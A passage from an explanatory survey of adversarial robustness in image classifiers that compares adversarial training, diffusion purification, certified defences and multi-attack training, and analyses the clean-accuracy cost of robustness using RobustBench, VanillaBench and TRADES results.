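Kassis and colleagues argue that the diffusion model used for purification is itself a network that an attacker can manipulate. They dispute the claim by supporters of purification that the model moves any input back towards natural images, which an ordinary classifier can handle. They prove that following the average gradient through many purifications shifts the distribution of purified images towards ones that the classifier gets wrong, so that the purifier itself produces the adversarial example.

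MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, takes the idea further by generating a new image from pure noise and using the incoming image only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy, but their attack left out the gradient through the guide, the only route by which the incoming image affects the result. When Kassis and colleagues included that gradient, a majority vote of 128 predictions classified 25.78% of the images correctly.

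### The best purification figure and the cost per image

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest purification result from a reasonably strong test. Its purifier adds far more noise than DiffPure. During denoising, it repeatedly pulls the image back towards the input image, but stops before the end. Otherwise it would rebuild the adversarial change along with the picture, and robust accuracy would be close to zero. The purifier needs so few denoising steps that the full gradient fits in memory.

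With a WideResNet-28-10, NADD kept 85.24% accuracy under BPDA, 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under 200-step PGD with the gradient averaged over 20 random draws. AutoAttack is therefore not the strictest test of a purifier, although it usually is for an adversarially trained network. A larger classifier raised NADD's accuracy under PGD to 60.01%, while adversarially trained networks in the same comparison kept between 65% and 70%.

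Nobody seems to have tested NADD under the protocol of Kassis and colleagues, so its 60% is the best figure that has not yet been overturned, but it may well drop under that protocol. Nguyen and colleagues also present their 44.23% on ImageNet as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but they compare it only with older adversarially trained networks, the best of which has 39.11%. An adversarially trained Swin-L had reached 59.6% by 2023.

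*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step BPDA attack. Its purifier is deterministic, so the attacker has no randomness to guess. But BPDA, which left DiffPure at 81.40%, only approximates gradients, so the result is weak evidence of how the purifier would do against exact ones.

Purification also moves computation from training to use. On an Nvidia H100 processor, Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image for NADD, 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's method, which purifies each image eight times. Kassis and colleagues, on an older A100, needed 5.29 seconds to purify one CIFAR-10 image once and 26.53 seconds for 128 copies. At 5.29 seconds each, the 10,000 test images would take almost 15 hours one at a time. An adversarially trained classifier needs only a single pass through the network, which takes a small fraction of a second.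 Because purification is so slow, researchers test purifiers on only a few hundred images.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" (2024) feeds a network several resolutions of an image with added noise, then combines predictions from several of the network's layers. An attacker would have to find one change to the image that makes most of these predictions wrong at once. This differs from mixing an adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one, where the robustness comes from adversarial training.

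The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence appeared to keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, against perturbations of up to 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence's randomness and the way it combines predictions severely mask the gradients. Standard adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

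An early version of the attackers' analysis had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, and they had to correct their claims. The corrected version also includes results from a second team that had been testing the defence separately. The defence keeps a little robustness, but far less than the 2017 PGD-trained network's 44%.

### A network of oscillators

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) claim higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any adversarially trained network. They report an average of 76.63% over five training runs for a network that never trains on adversarial examples.

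The network's features are oscillators, represented as vectors of fixed length that can only rotate. In each of three blocks, the vectors turn three times in response to the image and neighbouring vectors. If an attack disturbs a few vectors, their neighbours should bring them back into alignment. Before training on labels, the network learns to predict one distorted view of an image from another. Without this pretraining, robust accuracy was 64.98%.

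The threat model is the usual one, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and an attacker who has the weights. The arrows start in random positions, so the attacks average the gradient over several draws. The attacks are less demanding than the headline suggests, because the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences contains only the two Auto-PGD attacks, without FAB or Square Attack. Habibi and colleagues ran Square Attack separately, which left accuracy at 81.81%. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts left it at 76.10%, slightly lower than AutoAttack.

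They also made adversarial images on an undefended ResNet-50 and tested the oscillator network on them, and its accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attacker without access to the network therefore did better than one with full access. This is one of the warning signs from 2018 and the reverse of what happened with Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

The transfer result alone puts the network's accuracy below the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further. They adapted their attacks to this defence only by averaging over the random starts.

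It is also hard to explain why robust accuracy collapses to 0.03% when the arrows turn in four dimensions instead of two, while clean accuracy rises from 86.81% to 92.06%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two dimensions force the features into close agreement, which leaves no room for an attack. The two-dimensional version may also just hide its gradients, which would fit the transfer result. They trained one version with fixed starting positions, which scored 76.81%. A natural next test for that version would be the full AutoAttack, with all four attacks.

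The idea deserves attention if even part of the robustness is real, because training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/300 of the number used to train the record adversarially trained network.

### Randomised smoothing

A proof of robustness would end this cycle of claims and corrections. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, gives one for almost any classifier. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, and p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the result:

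R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image. If 90% of the cloud lies on the "cat" side of a flat boundary, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image. The theorem shows that no boundary of another shape would let the attacker succeed with a smaller change to the image.

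Suppose σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least 90%. The radius is then 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, which exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5.

The same proof is weak against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, a change within the 8/255 limit can have an ℓ2 size of 1.74, far beyond the radius of 0.64. Even if the classifier labelled all 10,000 copies "cat", the radius would be only about 1.60. More noise would enlarge it but also make the pictures harder to recognise.

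Carlini, Tramèr and others showed in 2022 that a diffusion model can remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. DiffPure also pairs a diffusion model with a classifier, but here the vote over many copies makes the proof possible. Carlini's team certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The best adversarially trained networks also score about 71%, but under a limit that allows much larger changes. A change of 4/255 to every value of a 224-by-224 image has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, twelve times the certified limit.

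CIFAR-10 allows a fairer comparison, since researchers test both certified defences and adversarial training at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Huanran Chen and colleagues reported certified accuracy of over 70% in 2024. A network that Wang, Pang and colleagues adversarially trained in 2023 keeps 84.86% accuracy under attack at nearly the same limit. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robustness and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true gap could be smaller than 15 points.

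### Interval bounds

For ℓ∞ limits, the simplest method is interval bound propagation, which tracks ranges instead of single values. If a pixel value is 0.60 and the attacker may change it by 0.03, the network receives a value between 0.57 and 0.63. The method calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges for the second layer, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image has a certificate.

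Interval arithmetic quickly produces ranges that are too wide, because it ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose two input values are 0.60 and 0.50, each can change by up to 0.03, and two units both compute the first minus the second. Each unit can then range from 0.04 to 0.16. The next layer subtracts one unit from the other and adds 0.1, and a positive result means "cat". The two units are always equal, so the result is always 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range of −0.02 to 0.22, so it can't rule out a wrong answer even though none is possible.

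Developers address this by adding the bounds to the training loss, so the network learns to keep its ranges narrow. This restricts what it can learn. On RobustBench, a small network from 2020 has 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255 and only 44.73% clean accuracy. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues reached about 40% provable and 55% clean accuracy with a network whose design limits how far its outputs can move when the input changes. Higher figures may have appeared since.

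### What a proof buys and what it costs

No later attack can lower the 2020 network's 32.24%, whereas DiffPure's 70.64% was lowered after about a year. A guaranteed 40% may be more useful than a measured 74% to someone who has to know the worst case.

However, the networks with 32% and 40% provable accuracy are less accurate on clean images than the record adversarially trained network is on attacked ones. Smoothing keeps more clean accuracy but has to classify thousands of copies of each image. Kassis and colleagues call its certification "computationally prohibitive" and point out that real attacks can exceed the certified limits and remain imperceptible.

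A proof of robustness is also reliable only if the program that checks it is correct. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, notes that the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Where the rivals stand

The table gives the highest figures from this and earlier sections for each limit. For purification, it uses the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results where researchers report both.

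| Test | Adversarial training | Purification | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 60.01% | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.86% | 83.75% | over 70% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 71.54% | 44.23% | no comparable figure |

Adversarial training clearly leads under both ℓ∞ limits. On CIFAR-10 it is almost 14 points ahead of the best purifier, whose score comes from the more lenient kind of test. On ImageNet the lead is 27 points, though part of that is due to larger classifiers and far more training data.

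Purification is competitive with adversarial training only under the ℓ2 limit, where Lee and Kim's method scores 83.75% with eight purifications per image. Kassis and colleagues re-tested purifiers only under ℓ∞ limits, so this near-tie still depends on the kind of test that overstated robustness elsewhere. Only certified methods guarantee robustness, and under the ℓ2 limit they no longer lose most of their accuracy.

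The tests of the oscillator network are too weak to rank it. They show that its robust accuracy is at most about 71%, and an attack designed for this network could reduce that figure by an unknown amount.

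## Attacks outside the trained perturbation limit

Nearly all the scores for adversarially trained networks so far come from attacks that stay within the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues also tested their 2017 networks on perturbations that weren't used in training. The networks did as well or better under smaller ℓ∞ limits. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the limit went a little past the training value of 0.3. They mention no such drop on CIFAR-10.

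The brightness thresholds that the MNIST network learned in its first layer can explain the drop. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the thresholds lie at about 0.3 and 0.7, so an attacker limited to 0.3 can't push a black background pixel or a white ink pixel across either. With a limit of 0.35, the attacker can push background pixels all over the image past the lower threshold.

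Training with a larger limit didn't help. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the network at limits from 0.1 to 1.0. When trained at 0.3, it was 91.14% accurate under PGD. When trained at 0.4, it was 11.35% accurate on both clean and attacked images, the same as labelling every digit a 1. A threshold at 0.5 would still separate black pixels from white ones at that limit, so the problem is probably the training rather than the task.

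### The ℓ1 attack on the MNIST network

Sharma and Chen's main experiment dropped the ℓ∞ limit altogether. They used an attack called EAD, which keeps the ℓ1 distance small. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so it favours changing a few pixels a lot over changing many slightly. EAD looks for the image x that minimises:

c · f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

Here x₀ is the original image and t is the wrong class the attacker wants. The function f decreases as the score of class t rises relative to the others, until t leads by a chosen margin. The other two terms penalise the ℓ1 distance and the squared ℓ2 distance, and c and β set the balance among the three terms. With β = 0, this is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

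Sharma and Chen made adversarial examples on three undefended networks and tested them on the defended one, without using its gradients. With a medium margin, 94.5% of the images fooled it. The average ℓ1 distance was 34 and the average ℓ2 distance was 4.2. The contest rules allow all 784 pixels to change by 0.3, which gives an ℓ1 distance of 235 and an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. The attack was well below both of these distances, but its largest change to a pixel averaged 0.97, more than three times the limit.

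They argue that such changes are less visible than PGD's, which cover the whole picture with noise. Their evidence is a visual comparison without test subjects, and its EAD images come from a smaller margin, at which only 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. The attack exceeds the 0.3 limit by design, so it doesn't refute any claim of robustness within that limit, but it does show that such robustness implies little about robustness to other small changes to a digit.

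Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had seemed to have some protection against such changes. Under PGD, it kept quite good accuracy up to an ℓ2 distance of 4.5, where the changes can also confuse people. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design and found that it had little real resistance. At an ℓ2 limit of 2, it kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses the network's answers but no gradients. Its accuracy under all the ℓ2 attacks combined was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network. At an ℓ1 limit of 10, the defended network did no better than the undefended one, with both at about 12%.

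The thresholds are again responsible, because they block the gradients of pixels below them. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker can raise a background pixel past 0.3, but PGD has no gradient to identify which pixels to raise. The missing gradients don't weaken an ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.3, who can't cross the threshold anyway. PGD training can thus produce a network that resists the attack it was trained on and masks its gradients from other attacks.

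### A box and a ball

An ℓ∞ limit allows every image in a box around the original, and an ℓ2 limit allows every image in a ball. The corner of a square is 1.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side, but in a box with 3,072 dimensions, one for each input value, it is √3,072, or about 55, times as far. The sides of the 8/255 box are 0.031 from the original image, while its corners, where every value has changed by 8/255, are 1.74 away. The standard ℓ2 ball has a radius of 0.5, so it extends well past the sides of the box but stops well short of its corners.

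A change with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 can lie inside or outside the box, depending on how it is spread. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, it changes each by 0.009, well inside the box. Spread evenly over about 254 values, it changes each by 8/255, the box's limit. Spread over fewer values, it falls outside. The usual ℓ1 limit on CIFAR-10, 2,000/255, likewise allows a change of 8/255 to each of 250 values, or a change from darkest to brightest in seven values.

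Training on the box therefore exposes a network to spread-out changes but not to concentrated ones. One would expect the resulting robustness to transfer partially, and Tramèr and Boneh measured this transfer on CIFAR-10 with the wide network design of Mądry and colleagues. They used 1,000 test images, an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and an ℓ1 limit of 2,000/255. In the last column, the attacker picks whichever kind of change works on each image.

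| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness transferred better from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ perturbations than in the other direction. Training on ℓ1 perturbations gave most of the ℓ∞ robustness that training directly on ℓ∞ gives, while training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave about a quarter of the ℓ1 robustness that training directly on ℓ1 gives.

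ℓ∞ training hardly helped against rotations and shifts, which move pixels instead of altering their brightness. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Under this attack, the ℓ∞-trained network had about 9% accuracy and the undefended one 5.9%. A network trained on rotations and shifts had about 83%, but it gained no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

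### One set of networks, many attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* reports a broader test of 48 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. It introduces four new attacks. Three add adversarial fog, snow or striped (Gabor) noise, and the fourth alters the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use. It also uses an elastic attack, which warps the picture.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so accuracy is hard to compare across attacks. The test therefore adds up a network's accuracy over six attack strengths, divides the total by the best result from training on that same attack, and multiplies by 100. A network that scores 50 is half as accurate as the best achieved by training on the attack. The "unforeseen" score is the average over six attacks, the five above and ℓ1.

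| ℓ∞ limit in training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a small ℓ∞ limit tripled the unforeseen score, so the robustness partly carries over, even to attacks that look nothing like pixel noise. Past a limit of 8/255, the network keeps getting more robust to ℓ∞ attacks but less robust to the others, and testing with only ℓ∞ attacks would miss this decline. Training on ℓ2 perturbations transferred better, with a top unforeseen score of 50.7, and improved the results for every attack except fog.

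In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and also scored each network relative to specialists. The best average score was 67.8, from a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with extra images. A network trained on ℓ2 changes alone, with a million synthetic images, was close behind at 65.4.

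Worst-case scores, meaning each network's lowest across all the attacks, were far lower. The best was 3.3, while guessing at random among ten classes would score at least 10. These scores exaggerate the networks' weakness, because the strongest ℓ∞ attacks in the set allow changes of 0.1, over three times the usual limit, and one bad result among 180 determines the score. The averages for single types of attack are more informative. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest, and no network averaged more than 38.5 against elastic warping.

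Some measures that raise ordinary robustness scores worked less well against these attacks. In separate experiments with a smaller family of networks, Dai and colleagues found that larger networks generally did worse across the range of attacks. Extra synthetic images raised the average score but not the worst-case score. Longer training also raised the average, but it lowered the worst case because the networks became less resistant to elastic warping.

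### Patches and everyday corruptions

A patch attack replaces a small part of the image with pixels of the attacker's choosing. A 50-by-50 patch covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image, and the attacker can change each of its 7,500 values by far more than 4/255. According to *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), printed patches and stickers are among the most widely used physical attacks on vision systems. Neither of the two benchmarks above includes them. Dai and colleagues use patches as their example of an attack unknown to a defender who prepared only for invisible changes.

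Recent work on patches often uses defences other than adversarial training. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tries to detect patches combined with ordinary image noise, including kinds of patch the detector wasn't trained on. *NAPPure* (2025) extends purification to patches, blur and geometric distortion, on the grounds that earlier purification defences each handled only one type.

Everyday corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise are much easier to withstand than those designed by an attacker. In the ImageNet tests, random fog and snow hardly affected classifiers, while versions optimised against the network caused confident errors, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones. Good results on random corruptions are therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. Croce and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for common corruptions, and *A Guide to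 Robust Generalization* (2025) tests networks on twelve of them alongside AutoAttack under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits.

Training methods that don't use adversarial examples can also help, though less. AugMix, which trains a model on random mixtures of distorted images, raised a ResNet-50's score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

### Training on several attacks at once

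The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of change the attacker might use. Suppose there are n kinds, with permitted sets S₁ to Sₙ. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two objectives. One minimises the average loss over the kinds:

min over θ of E [ (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The other minimises the loss from whichever kind does the most damage to each image:

min over θ of E [ maxᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

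The developer runs all n attacks on each training image, then trains on all the results or, in the worst-case version, only on the one with the highest loss. The worst-case version suits an attacker who can choose among the attacks. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly better than training on all the results, as the table above shows, though the difference is within the sampling error. It kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose the attack, against 16.4% for ℓ∞ training and 53.1% for ℓ1 training. Its accuracy was 5.3 points below that of ℓ∞ training under ℓ∞ attacks, and 3.7 points below that of ℓ1 training under ℓ1 attacks.

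Training against all three attack types reduced accuracy much more on MNIST. Networks trained separately against each type kept 91.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 78.5% under ℓ1 and 71.8% under ℓ2. The best network trained on all three kept 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them, partly because it had learned the thresholds and masked its gradients during training.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems no network can be robust to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. For example, a dataset might have one strong feature, equal to +1 for most examples of one class and −1 for most of the other, and 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages ±300 with a standard deviation of 100, so it identifies the class almost perfectly. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature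 but can change the sum by at most 2. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can't flip the strong feature but can change the sum by 600, enough to swap the two classes' averages.

The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of a positive example, and the ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature of a negative one. Both examples then have a positive strong feature and negative weak ones. They look the same but have different labels, so no classifier can get both right, and its accuracy under the two attacks can't average more than 50%. The conflict is evidently milder for photographs, since the measured loss on CIFAR-10 was only a few points.

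A network that resists each kind of change may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh combined part of the permitted rotation and shift with part of the permitted ℓ∞ change. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one and 56.0% when the attacker could blend them. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, blending lowered accuracy by only three points.

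The other drawback is that computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. With ten steps for ℓ∞ and twenty for ℓ1, each training image needs thirty attack steps instead of the ten for ℓ∞ alone. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), by Maini, Wong and Kolter, combines the searches into one, which at each step tries a move under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Other methods run one attack per image. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes one that picks the attack at random with fixed probabilities and another that favours the attacks the network currently resists least. According to the paper, the second becomes computationally demanding with many attacks.

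Training on more types of attack doesn't necessarily protect a model against new ones. On ImageNet, training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice as much computation as training on ℓ2 alone, but raised the score against unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

### Attacks that nobody trained for

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2021. It limits how far the attacker can move the image in the internal features of another network, a broader measure of similarity that tracks human judgement better than pixel distances do. In tests by Dai and colleagues, networks trained this way ranked first and second for worst-case robustness, but their scores were only about 3. Their clean accuracy was about 72%, among the lowest in the comparison.

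Another approach is to update the network when a new attack appears. Talluri reviews continual robust training, a 2025 method by Sihui Dai and others that adds a penalty on the network's raw scores to help it stay resistant to earlier attacks. They tested it on more than 100 combinations of attacks. Talluri objects that these all came from a fixed list, so the results don't guarantee resistance to a new type of attack. The network also remains exposed to a new attack until somebody notices it and retrains the network.

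There is still a gap between the average and worst case, which Talluri measured at 23.5 percentage points in tests of leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several norms. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) addresses robustness over a whole range of perturbation limits, and *TaFD* (2026) separates an image's frequencies to deal with different kinds of attack.

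### Is a small pixel limit worth defending against?

Critics say real attackers don't keep to the limit. Sharma and Chen called the 0.3 limit unrealistic in 2017. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* gives the example of advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. Advertisers don't have to stay within 8/255, and they change their methods when a defence catches up. Many attackers also don't need their changes to be invisible. A sticker on a road sign, for example, can be in plain view as long as drivers ignore it.

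Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined classes of attack a "stepping stone" and listed better measures of visual similarity as future work. They never presented the ℓ∞ limit as a full description of what an attacker can do. Tramèr and Boneh, despite their results, think it unfair to accuse the MNIST network of overfitting to ℓ∞ attacks, because it does exactly what it was trained to do. A precise limit also lets researchers check one another's claims, as Carlini and colleagues argued.

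Defenders of the benchmark add that robust networks have other uses. Croce and colleagues publish the weights of more than 80 of these networks for use in other tasks. They have also studied how the networks perform when the data shifts, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how well attacks transfer between them.

The measurements support part of each position. Training at 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, tripled the score against attacks not used in training, so solving the simple case helps with harder ones. But that network still had less than half the accuracy of the specialists, and training with a larger limit raised the ℓ∞ score while making other weaknesses worse. A developer who expects stickers, rotations or warped images has to test for them directly, because ℓ∞ leaderboard rank is a poor guide to how a network will handle them.

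## The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. In the 2017 experiments, the wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Most papers on defences report clean accuracy only for the defended model, so readers can't see how much the defence reduced it. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, adds the comparison with ordinary training for all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards.

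### What the leaderboard models lost

*VanillaBench* compares each model's clean accuracy with that of several undefended ones. The closest comparison is with an undefended network of the same design, or a similar one if nobody has published a figure for that design. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best undefended model | Gap to median undefended model | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to same design only |
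|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images for each.

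The averages cover models from 2018 to 2024, and newer models lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, mean clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit average 93.7% clean accuracy, about six points above the leaderboard average. For a developer choosing a network today, these models are a better guide than the historical mean.

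### How the baseline changes the answer

The most robust CIFAR-10 network, the WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy. Its cost depends on the undefended network used for comparison:

| Undefended network | Clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best published model | 99.50% | 5.8 |
| WideResNet-28-10, its designers' figure | 96.0% | 2.3 |
| WideResNet-40-8, its designers' figure | 95.34% | 1.7 |
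| WideResNet-28-10, as listed on RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.1 |

The two figures for the WideResNet-28-10 differ by more than a point, so even comparing networks of the same design leaves some uncertainty. None of these comparisons is quite fair, because the record network also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The fairest comparison would be with an undefended network of the same design trained on the same images.

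The gap to the best model partly reflects differences in training data. *VanillaBench* tries to exclude models that used extra data, but its filter evidently doesn't work, because the best figure on each dataset is the same with or without it. On ImageNet that figure is 91.0%, from CoCa, which was trained on billions of images with text.

Comparing robust networks with undefended ones of the same design also has weaknesses. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, *VanillaBench* uses a stand-in, such as a WideResNet-40-8 for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Leaving out the stand-ins lowers the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 points to 14.0, but only ten models remain. All 30 ImageNet matches count as exact, although some of the robust networks have a convolutional stem that their undefended counterparts lack.

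*VanillaBench* also treats every leaderboard entry as adversarially trained, but roughly eight of the 98 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit were not. The largest gap to the best undefended model, 54.8 points, belongs to the certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy. Without it, the mean gap would be 11.6 points instead of 12.0. The 7.6-point average seems to exclude this network, since two of the 98 models had no match and the largest gap among the rest is 15.8 points. The four entries with almost no robustness have 89% to 94% clean accuracy, so they make the accuracy lost to robustness look slightly smaller than it is. These errors matter much less than the choice of baseline.

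### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable. They proved this for an artificial dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the label with probability p, and each weak feature averages +η for one class and −η for the other. Tramèr and Boneh later used a similar dataset in their proof about ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

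As in that example, suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Together, the weak features give the right label 99.9% of the time, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.06 can reverse them. If p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker's limit is at least 2η, then:

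robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The bound rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy.

Counting examples shows where the bound comes from. Out of 1,000 examples, the strong feature is right in about 950 and wrong in 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature in at most ten of those 50, or 20%. The attacker now reverses the weak features in the other 950, which makes them look just like the 50. The classifier therefore still follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time, but the strong feature is now right, so this gives at most 190 correct answers in 1,000. In the original 50, every feature now points to the wrong label, and a classifier that answered against all of them would lose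 clean accuracy on other examples.

More training data can't remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the data distribution. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, by contrast, enough data gives both ordinary and robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in real images. Linear classifiers trained on MNIST became more accurate and less robust as they used more of the weakly informative pixels. In another experiment, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the whole training set was available. The theorem proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict. These experiments make such a conflict plausible for photographs, but they don't show how much of the measured gap it explains.

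### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, offer developers a way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They divide a classifier's robust error into the ordinary error on clean images and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that a permitted change can push across a decision boundary. For the record CIFAR-10 network, the ordinary error is 6.3% and the boundary error is at least 20.0%.

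The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the image x. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term, which doesn't involve the correct label, measures how far an attacker can move the output from its value on the clean image. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. If the weight is too large, the network can keep the loss low by giving nearly the same output for every image.

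Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a limit of 0.031:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight on robustness increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gains 18 points of robust accuracy and loses four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 gains six and loses five. The main result comes from a WideResNet-34-10 trained with a weight of 6. Its clean accuracy was 84.92%, compared with 95.29% after ordinary training.

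### Are the classes too close together?

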